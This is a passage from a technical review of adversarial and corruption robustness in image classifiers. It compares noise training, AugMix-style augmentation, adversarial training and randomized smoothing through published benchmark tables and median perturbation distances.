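Training on learned noise made the network tolerate Gaussian noise 3.5 times as long and learned noise six times as long. The gain under attack was much smaller. Attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.001, about a quarter of one level out of 255, still changed the label of most images that the noise-trained networks classify correctly when clean. The median ℓ∞ distance for these networks is therefore below 0.001, as it is for the ordinary network, while the ImageNet leaderboard allows four levels.

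Part of the gain on ImageNet-C comes from its noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise. Without them, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.7%.

### AugMix and similar recipes under attack

Recipes such as AugMix train on rotated, recoloured and blended images, so they have less obvious reason than noise training to move the boundary. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, tested five of them with PGD attacks. PixMix blends images with patterned pictures such as fractals, RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug pass images through another network that alters their appearance. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, converted here from error rates to accuracies:

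| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | ℓ2 attack, size 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 69.5% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| AugMix | 95.6% | 84.8% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 80.4% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| PixMix | 95.8% | 89.4% | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepAugment | 80.9% | 68.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| StyleAug | 90.6% | 69.5% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

AugMix and PixMix improve ℓ2 robustness, and their higher clean accuracy explains only part of the improvement. Among the clean images that each network classifies correctly, the ℓ2 attack fails on about 25% with ordinary training, 31% with AugMix and 36% with PixMix. RandAugment's small gain disappears when only these images are counted.

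The ℓ2 figures are probably much too high for every network. The attack took 20 steps of 0.0125, which add up to 0.25, half the stated limit of 0.5. RobustBench's ordinary network scores 0% at the same limit under AutoAttack. Yoo and Yoon acknowledge that they didn't try more sophisticated attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, so the gains of AugMix and PixMix might shrink under a stronger attack. Even this attack succeeded on well over half the images for all six networks, so every median ℓ2 distance is below 0.5.

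On larger images, training for corruptions can greatly improve corruption accuracy without increasing adversarial distance much. On ImageNet, DeepAugment raised accuracy on corrupted images by 12.7 points, but raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.25 by only 0.8 points, from 23.8% to 24.6%. AugMix changed accuracy under the same attack by 0.1 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a version with fewer classes and smaller images, PixMix raised corruption accuracy by 13 points but lowered accuracy under the ℓ2 attack by almost 6 points.

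Yoo and Yoon attribute the differences to how many augmented images fall close to the original. They prove, under idealized assumptions, that covering this neighbourhood leads training to weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, and that such weights generalize better. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix's images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the original, and none of StyleAug's do, which fits their results. PixMix fits less well, because only 0.12% of its images lie that close, yet its network was more robust than AugMix's under ℓ2 attack on both CIFAR datasets.

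### Adversarially trained networks on corrupted images

The evidence on the reverse effect looked contradictory for some years. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, whereas Rusak and colleagues found that it cost ten points on ImageNet-C. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, showed that much depends on the perturbation size used in training. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

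| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ size 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ size 8/255 | 73.8% |
| Adversarial, best ℓ2 size | 83.4% |

Adversarial training with the usual perturbation size of 8/255 removes the whole benefit. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean accuracy, which grows with the perturbation size and also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. So the network with the largest minimum distances to the decision boundary is not the most accurate on corrupted images, even among networks that differ only in the strength of their training attack.

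The ℓ2 perturbations used in training were about 0.1 long, while the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are roughly ten times as long. So moving the boundary slightly farther away in the worst direction can help against much larger changes in ordinary directions. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ℓ2 adversarial training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Averages also hide large losses on particular corruptions. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the most severe loss of contrast left the ordinary network with 85.7% accuracy, the adversarially trained one with 55.3%, and one trained on noise with σ = 0.1 with 19.4%. In the heaviest fog, the figures were 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%. A network that has learned to ignore small pixel changes may also ignore the faint detail left in fog, but these studies did not test that explanation. Kireev and colleagues also saw losses on fog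 and contrast with every method in their comparison of simple baselines.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Gaussian noise of a given σ has nearly the same length every time, so the noisy copies of an image lie near the surface of a sphere around it. Kireev and colleagues point out that training on noise minimizes the average loss on this surface and does not constrain the points inside. Adversarial training instead minimizes the worst loss anywhere in the ball around the image.

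They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A network trained only on noisy images with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at a noise level just below 0.05 and did worse with either less or more noise. Leaving half of each batch clean reduced this problem. Together with retuning the noise level, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured the two kinds of robustness side by side on 229 networks. Their "probabilistic robustness" is the chance that a correct prediction survives random noise in which no value changes by more than a limit γ. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise:

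| Training | Clean accuracy | Survives noise, γ = 0.03 | Survives noise, γ = 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The noise-trained network withstands small noise 99.1% of the time but has no measurable robustness to AutoAttack. The flat-boundary formula shows how both can be true. Uniform noise with γ = 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017 per value, so an image with a 1% error rate in this noise would have a boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.04. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, an attacker can cross it by changing each value by 0.0007, which is about a fifth of one level, while the CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows changes of up to eight levels.

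A method that trains on the worst few of many random noise samples did no better. Its model kept 33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, so the decision boundary was still close and the PGD attack had often failed to find it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides robustness to random noise "for free", and suggest that separate training for it may have limited practical use. Their measure favours this conclusion because it counts only images that each network already labels correctly. Multiplying their scores by clean accuracy shows that, under small noise, the noise-trained network labels roughly 93% of all images correctly and the adversarially trained one 84%. At γ = 0.12, the noise-trained network gets about 66% and the adversarially trained one 80%. Someone who expects only mild noise would therefore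 do better with noise training. The benchmark's noise also doesn't include fog or lost contrast, where adversarial training did harm in the earlier tests.

Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, added six kinds of random noise, all too faint to notice, to CIFAR-10 images. One was ℓ2 noise of length 0.5. Averaged across the six kinds, the noise raised an ordinary network's error rate from 5.4% to about 6.3%. By contrast, an attacker who can choose the direction of an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can mislead RobustBench's ordinary network on every image.

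Training on random noise from one norm gave good robustness to random noise from nearly all other norms, whereas adversarial training in ℓ∞ transfers poorly to ℓ1. Siedel and colleagues found that samples of random noise from similar norms largely cover the same region of the image space, but an attacker can look for the rare points where the regions differ. The exception was noise that sets a few values to their minimum or maximum. Its samples hardly overlap with the rest, and networks trained on it gained little robustness to other noise.

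Adding a mixture of such noises to AugMix lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 37.9% to 34.5%. The error fell only on the noise corruptions and stayed at about 36% on the remaining types. Siedel and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their networks' minimum distances remain unknown.

Small changes to an image sometimes cause errors as an attack would, even when nobody designed them to. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network labelled 57% of images correctly in the heaviest Gaussian noise, but only 10% in the published version of the same test, whose images had been saved as compressed JPEG files. The difference between the two versions is hard to see.

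### Combining augmentation with adversarial training

Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with a cheap form of adversarial training, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). LPIPS is a measure of visual similarity based on a network's internal activations. RLAT takes a single gradient step to perturb several of these internal layers as well as the image, and limits the ℓ2 size of the change in each. The combination improved accuracy on corrupted images:

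| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted 100-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 88.5% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty and RLAT | 89.6% | 61.1% |

The consistency penalty discourages different predictions for versions of the same image. RLAT on its own took 1.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training and 1.3 hours for simple one-step adversarial training. Adding RLAT to AugMix lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points. Kireev and colleagues tuned the perturbation sizes for corruption accuracy, which favours small perturbations, so higher corruption accuracy need not mean that a much larger perturbation is needed to change a prediction.

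RobustAugMix aims at both goals directly. AugMix with its consistency penalty compares predictions on the clean image and two augmented copies. RobustAugMix replaces one of these copies with an adversarial one. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, report that it keeps high clean accuracy at the expense of accuracy under attack. They propose a further change, called RTDA:

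- **AugMix:** L(clean) + λ × disagreement(clean, augmented, augmented)
- **RobustAugMix:** L(clean) + λ × disagreement(clean, augmented, adversarial)
- **RTDA:** L(adversarial) + λ × disagreement(clean, augmented, adversarial)

L is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. RTDA trains the network to label the adversarial image correctly, whereas RobustAugMix only trains it to make similar predictions for that image and the other two, without using the adversarial image's true label directly.

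On lung ultrasound images, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy at the largest perturbation tested, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix, although RTDA lost some accuracy on clean images. On chest X-rays, RTDA was more robust than AugMix and RobustAugMix, but plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points better than RTDA under strong attacks. On mammograms, RTDA beat every other method over most of the perturbation range.

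These results are weaker evidence about natural changes than about attacks. The only natural change tested was a shift in contrast, and the augmented training images already included such shifts. The datasets are also small (3,119 to 9,173 images), and PGD was the only attack tested.

Both combined methods need a lot of computation because they search for an adversarial image at every training step. With the seven search steps used here, each image needs about ten forward and backward passes (seven for the search and three for the loss), compared with three for AugMix and one for ordinary training.

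PRBench includes a combined method, AT-PR, that instead aims to remove the errors random noise is likely to hit. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial image surrounded by the largest region of errors. On CIFAR-10, it reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, and each pass through the training data took 160 seconds. KL-PGD, a variant of standard adversarial training that uses the perturbation found to change the predicted probabilities most, scored slightly higher on both, at 87.6% and 44.8%, and took 27 seconds per pass. AT-PR did better under random noise, but by less than one percentage point.

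## What do direct comparisons of the defence types show?

No published study appears to run the same attack from the same image pairs on all three types of classifier: adversarially trained, smoothed and corruption-trained. Existing tests compare two types at a time. In these tests, adversarially trained networks were much more robust to attack than corruption-trained ones on CIFAR-10. Whether adversarially trained or smoothed classifiers are more robust depends on the attack and the perturbation size.

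### The missing three-way test

The test by Swaminathan and Akgün comes closest in design. It used five label-only searches from the same 1,000 image pairs, but all four of its networks were undefended. Later, in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop of images that all keep that label, then tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that keep it too. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, in six standard ImageNet classifiers. This result doesn't help to rank defences, because a region can have no holes in this sense and still have a boundary very close to every photograph.

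The two-family comparisons also leave a gap, because nobody appears to have run the same attack on smoothed and corruption-trained classifiers.

### Early tests of adversarial training and randomized defences

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 models, most of them defended, with 15 attacks. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks had ℓ∞ adversarial training: PGD-AT uses the standard method, and TRADES adds a term that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Another defence, random self-ensemble (RSE), injects noise into the network and averages the predictions. RSE has no certificate, but it is the closest relative of randomized smoothing in the CIFAR-10 test. These are the median ℓ∞ distances:

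| Attack | Uses | Ordinary | PGD-AT | TRADES | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | gradients | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| DeepFool | gradients | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| NATTACK | class scores | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| SPSA | class scores | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.208 |
| NES | class scores | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.293 |

RSE looks five times as robust as TRADES under NES, but BIM changes RSE's predictions with perturbations one-sixteenth the size of those NES finds. Dong and colleagues attribute this to RSE's random predictions, which make the gradients that NES and SPSA estimate from scores unreliable. Their gradient attacks on RSE used the expected gradient over the noise. Judged by the smallest perturbation in each column, both adversarially trained networks are more robust than RSE.

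Label-only attacks had the same problem with RSE. On ImageNet, the two randomized defences had the highest accuracy in most of the score-based and label-only tests, while an adversarially trained network did best under gradient attacks. A label-only comparison can therefore favour smoothed classifiers if each vote uses too few noisy copies.

*Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) compares an ordinary network, Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing, a smoothed classifier trained with Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv attack, and the paper's own method, HeatSmoothing. HeatSmoothing retrains a network to imitate its own average output over noisy copies of an image, so the retrained network needs no noise at prediction time. The comparison uses gradient attacks that also average over noisy copies of the image, with 25 copies per step on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-10.

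They did not attack a plain adversarially trained network. The median ℓ2 distances were:

| Classifier | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Randomized smoothing | 2.68 | 1.21 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 3.56 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| HeatSmoothing | 2.76 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

On ImageNet, the defences multiply the distance by 2.6 to 3.5 when it is measured with PGD, but only by 1.2 to 1.4 when it is measured with DDN. SmoothAdv ranks first under PGD, and plain randomized smoothing ranks first under DDN. PGD isn't designed to find short perturbations, and its perturbations are 1.2 times as long as DDN's on the ordinary network and 3.1 times as long on SmoothAdv. The ImageNet distances are also longer than in most tests because the attack had to remove the correct label from the network's top five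 guesses.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that even DDN had not reached the smallest perturbations after its 20 steps. Its median for the ordinary network is 0.49, whereas Paiton and colleagues found a median of about 0.11 for theirs. With an overshoot that large, the small differences between the four CIFAR-10 classifiers mean little.

### Certificates for adversarially trained networks

Researchers can get a certificate for an adversarially trained network by using it as the base classifier for randomized smoothing, but the network has not learned to recognise images with heavy noise. Campbell and colleagues found a median certified radius of only 0.08 for an ℓ2-trained ImageNet network. Retraining it for one epoch with their method raised the median to 0.42.

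Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, left the trained weights alone. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages collected during training. Noise shifts these averages, so Nandy and colleagues recomputed them on clean images with added noise. A second technique, Auto-Noise, chooses a noise level for each test image. The table gives clean accuracy and the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, with misclassified images counted as zero:

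| Base network | Fixed noise: accuracy | Fixed noise: radius | Adapted, Auto-Noise: accuracy | Adapted, Auto-Noise: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 0.04 | 59.6% | 0.15 |
| Trained on noise | 62.1% | 0.49 | 78.3% | 0.70 |
| SmoothAdv | 57.6% | 0.73 | 61.2% | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 13.8% | 0.15 | 70.8% | 0.76 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 30.4% | 0.37 | 62.0% | 1.10 |

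With fixed noise, both adversarially trained networks rank below both networks built for smoothing. After adaptation, the ℓ2-trained network has the largest radius. So an adversarially trained network's low certified radius may be due more to how the network handles noise than to its decision boundary.

The larger radii cover the complete classifier only if Auto-Noise's choice of noise level has its own certificate, as in dual smoothing. They also describe a new smoothed classifier, not the adversarially trained network as people normally use it.

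### Comparing an upper limit with a lower limit

As with Salman and colleagues' old and new models, one classifier is more robust than another at a given perturbation size if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, even if nobody has tested the two together. The table compares Paiton and colleagues' ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 with the fixed-noise SmoothAdv classifier in Nandy and colleagues' test. The ResNet-50 figures are the shares of images whose predictions the attack did not change, multiplied by clean accuracy.

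| ℓ2 size | Adversarially trained, at most | SmoothAdv, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 38% |
| 1.75 | about 11% | 22% |

The last figure for the ResNet-50 is interpolated linearly between perturbation sizes 1 and 2. At 0.5, the limits don't show which model is more robust. At 1.75, SmoothAdv is probably more robust, since its lower limit is twice the ResNet-50's upper limit. The average distance over all images is at most about 0.85 for the ResNet-50 and at least 0.73 for SmoothAdv, which is too close to rank them.

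The ResNet-50 results come from only 100 images, so the standard error at perturbation size 1.0 is about five percentage points. The model's developers trained it against perturbations of up to 0.5, and training against larger ones might improve its accuracy at 1.75. The results therefore compare two particular classifiers rather than their families.

### Recent tests of the two families

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, trained ResNet-18 in several ways on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training gave 84.2% clean accuracy and 49.4% robust accuracy, while randomized smoothing gave 74.4% and 66.1%. The two robust scores come from different tests, so they don't show that smoothing is more robust. The adversarially trained network was tested against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The smoothed classifier was tested with an ℓ2 limit equal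 to its noise level, 0.25, which allows a change of only about 1.2/255 per value when spread evenly.

The main purpose of their experiment was to find unusually weak predictions:

1. They gave 1% of the training images a wrong label. These images are the "canaries".
2. They trained the network and kept the canaries on which it had learned the wrong label.
3. They searched for a small perturbation that made the network return the true label.

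With standard adversarial training, 91.1% of the learned canaries returned to their true label within the perturbation limit, whereas an ordinary attack changed 36.8% of correct predictions. For the smoothed classifier, the shares were 26.9% and 8.3%. Its average certified radius was 0.45 on ordinary images and 0.06 on canaries, and no canary changed label inside its certified radius. Both types of classifier therefore make some predictions that are much easier to change than their averages suggest. But the canaries are deliberate labelling errors, so their distances don't estimate the minimum distance for ordinary photographs.

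*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) compares defences on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network kept about 54.6% accuracy under every version of PGD, and smoothing was consistently worse. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a smoothed network scored highest under the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, at 72.58%, but the undefended version of the same network scored only slightly lower. This ranking is weak evidence for smoothing, because an attack that leaves an undefended network with such high accuracy has probably missed most of the small perturbations that change its predictions.

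*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. Black-box attacks don't use the target network's gradients. Many of these were transfer attacks, which build the perturbation on another network, called a surrogate. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, had a success rate of 87.39% on an undefended network and 2.17% on an adversarially trained one from 2020. Scionis and colleagues' gradient attacks reduced every adversarially trained ImageNet network they tested to 54% accuracy or less at the same size, so LGV's low success rate doesn't mean that only 2% of images have a label change within this distance.

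The choice of surrogate also affects how robust a model appears. With adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate of the BASES attack against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Across all attacks and targets, Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points. A family of defences can therefore look robust to a transfer attack merely because the surrogate came from a different family. Label-only searches such as HopSkipJump and CGBA avoid this problem because they use no surrogate.

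### Adversarially trained and corruption-trained networks

*RAMP* (2024), a paper on training against several norms, includes a comparison with Winning Hand, a method for natural corruptions. All the CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, and none trained on the attacks in the test. The fog, snow and Gabor attacks search for the most damaging pattern of that kind, the elastic attack warps the image, and the JPEG attack changes its compressed form. The table gives accuracies:

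| Test | ℓ1-trained | ℓ2-trained | ℓ∞-trained | Winning Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions | 78.2% | 77.2% | 73.4% | 91.1% |
| Fog attack | 41.4% | 48.7% | 44.7% | 74.5% |
| Gabor attack | 40.5% | 44.1% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| ℓ0 attack | 79.0% | 67.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Snow attack | 22.9% | 26.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| Elastic attack | 48.9% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 12.6% |
| JPEG attack | 48.4% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
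| Average over the six attacks | 46.9% | 47.5% | 46.2% | 42.7% |
| Correct under all six | 12.8% | 16.2% | 19.1% | 0.0% |

The corruption-trained network beats all three others under the fog and Gabor attacks, and its average is only a few points lower. But the JPEG attack succeeds against it on every image, so no image withstands all six attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, training on noise also failed on every image under AutoAttack.

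Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise improved the average score on natural corruptions by about the same amount, though adversarial training helped more with blur and noise training helped more with noise.

### Are the differences between families larger than those within them?

A good answer would need several classifiers from each family under the same attack. Until someone runs that test, the published results at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 give a rough picture:

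| Family | Share of images classified correctly | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) | 58–85% | upper, from strong attacks |
| Smoothed | 32–63% | lower, from certificates |
| Corruption-trained | 9–35% | upper, from a weak attack |

The ranges for adversarial and corruption training don't overlap, and a stronger attack on the corruption-trained networks could only lower their scores. The gap between the groups is clearly larger than the variation within either one. The table leaves out a few adversarially trained networks, including two trained in ℓ0 that scored below 8% and one that failed completely.

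Nobody has tested smoothed and corruption-trained classifiers against each other directly, but the table allows an indirect comparison. Most of the smoothed classifiers have certified accuracies above 35%, the highest accuracy of any corruption-trained network even under a weak attack. Those smoothed classifiers are therefore more robust at this perturbation size, although their clean accuracy is lower. The table can't rank smoothed against adversarially trained classifiers, because it gives only lower bounds on robust accuracy for the smoothed ones and upper bounds for the adversarially trained ones.

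The evidence on architecture appears inconsistent. Djilani and colleagues found that architecture and model size had little effect within a family of defences, and Paiton and colleagues found that the training method mattered more than architecture. But in Jung and Szyller's tests with 1% canaries, the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training varied with architecture, from 51.3% for ResNet-18 to 40.2% for a small vision transformer and 37.2% for EfficientNet.

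Differences in clean accuracy explain most of that gap. Clean accuracy was 81.2%, 68.8% and 57.0% for the three networks, and 63%, 58% and 65% of their correct predictions survived the attack. Architecture had a large effect on clean accuracy but much less effect on the share of correct predictions that survived.

### What else differs between the classifiers

Several differences between classifiers can be mistaken for an effect of the defence, including clean accuracy and extra training data. Salman and colleagues' best smoothed classifiers and the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network both used training data beyond the standard images. Comparing either with a classifier trained only on the standard images would mix the effect of the defence with that of the extra data.

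The ranking also depends on the strength of each defence, and there is no natural way to match a value of ε in adversarial training to a value of σ in smoothing. An evaluator who picks one value of each might be comparing a weak setting of one defence with a strong setting of the other.

ImageNet classifiers don't all take the same input size, so image resolution affects comparisons even within one dataset. Dong and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, therefore divided ℓ2 distances by the square root of the number of input values.

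### Matching defences on clean accuracy

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) proposes comparing smoothing methods at equal clean accuracy instead of equal noise level. Its main example compares Gaussian noise with uniform noise, which draws each change evenly from a fixed range. These are the results for ℓ1 certificates at σ = 0.25:

| Noise | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
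|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 86.4% | 0.331 |

Uniform noise is clearly better than Gaussian noise when the paper compares them at the same clean accuracy. Gaussian noise has a larger average radius, but it lowers clean accuracy by ten points.

The fixed σ also limits the radius that uniform noise can certify. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 never changes a value by more than λ = 0.25 × √3, or 0.43. Suppose every noisy copy votes for the same class and an attacker changes one value by δ. The old and new ranges of noise then overlap except for a share δ/(2λ), so the class keeps at least 1 − δ/(2λ) of the vote. This is a majority as long as δ is below λ, so the largest possible ℓ1 radius is 0.43. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and with it, about 40% of images had a certified radius of 0.5 or more. More uniform noise would raise the limit, and the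 clean accuracy of 86.4% is high enough to allow it.

The same idea can be used across defence families. An evaluator would take several versions of each defence, with different values of ε, σ or augmentation strength, plot each version's median distance against its clean accuracy, and compare the two curves at the same accuracy. In Nandy and colleagues' table, the adapted SmoothAdv and ℓ2-trained networks happen to have similar clean accuracies, 61.2% and 62.0%. The ℓ2-trained network's average radius is 21% larger, subject to the caveat about Auto-Noise.

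The families can be matched on accuracy only where their accuracies overlap. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reaches 86.6% at σ = 0.25, close to the 87.5% average for ℓ∞-trained networks. Good corruption-trained networks score about 95%, and lowering their accuracy to match the others would be artificial. It would be fairer to report that they have a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

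Two classifiers with equal accuracy can get different images right, so the evaluator still has to measure distances on images that both get right. Matching classifiers on accuracy also doesn't remove the effect of extra training data, which can raise both accuracy and robustness.

### What the found perturbations look like

For an ordinary network, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is usually invisible or looks like faint noise. Large targeted perturbations for adversarially trained networks often look like the target class, so a bird may gain recognisable features of a dog. Large perturbations for smoothed classifiers also resemble the target class, so appearance doesn't reliably distinguish these two defences.

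The perturbations that change a robust network's predictions also become visible sooner, because they are longer. Among Paiton and colleagues' perpendicular directions, the changes became noticeable around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

The attack can also create a false resemblance. If a label-only search from an image pair stops early, the result still contains part of the target photograph, whatever the defence. Before interpreting the pictures, an evaluator should check that the distance has stopped falling or use an attack that starts from the source image.

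### Large changes that leave the prediction unchanged

A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when the image has changed too much. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) looked for perturbations of at least a chosen ℓ2 length that leave the prediction unchanged. The search follows the gradient that increases confidence in the correct label, and moves the image farther away whenever it gets too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept its original label with nearly 100% confidence at every length tested, up to about 16.

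Five people then tried to name what the altered images showed. Borji also gave them images with random noise of the same length:

| ℓ2 length | Network keeps its label | People correct, found perturbation | People correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

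The human figures are imprecise, with only 12 to 23 judgements per length for the found perturbations, but the fall from 88% to 9% is too large to be due to chance.

An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD was as vulnerable as the undefended one, with an attack success rate of 100% at the largest length. Borji reports a correlation of about −0.02 between ordinary robustness and resistance to this attack, but this is weak evidence because the attack succeeded almost every time on every model, so resistance hardly varied. Randomized smoothing resisted the attack only at small lengths, and this result is hard to interpret because its base network had not trained on noise and lost much of its clean accuracy.

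A large minimum distance is desirable only while the image still shows its original class. Measuring clean accuracy would reveal a classifier that gives every image the same label, but not one that labels ordinary photographs correctly and keeps those labels after the images become unrecognisable.

The distances in current comparisons are mostly too short to change what object people see in an image. Borji's participants recognised images altered by perturbations of length 2.5 as well as they recognised the originals, and 2.5 is about three times the median distance for Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But Borji's perturbations were not designed to make one object look like another. Perturbations that do this can be shorter, like the one of length 1.12 that made a ship resemble a car. If future classifiers reach medians of several units, evaluators will need to ask people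 what the perturbed images show before treating a longer distance as better.

A classifier can be correct to keep its label on an image that people can't recognise. Borji's participants identified only 8% of images with random noise of length 12, but the base network of a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 has to classify CIFAR-10 images under slightly longer noise.
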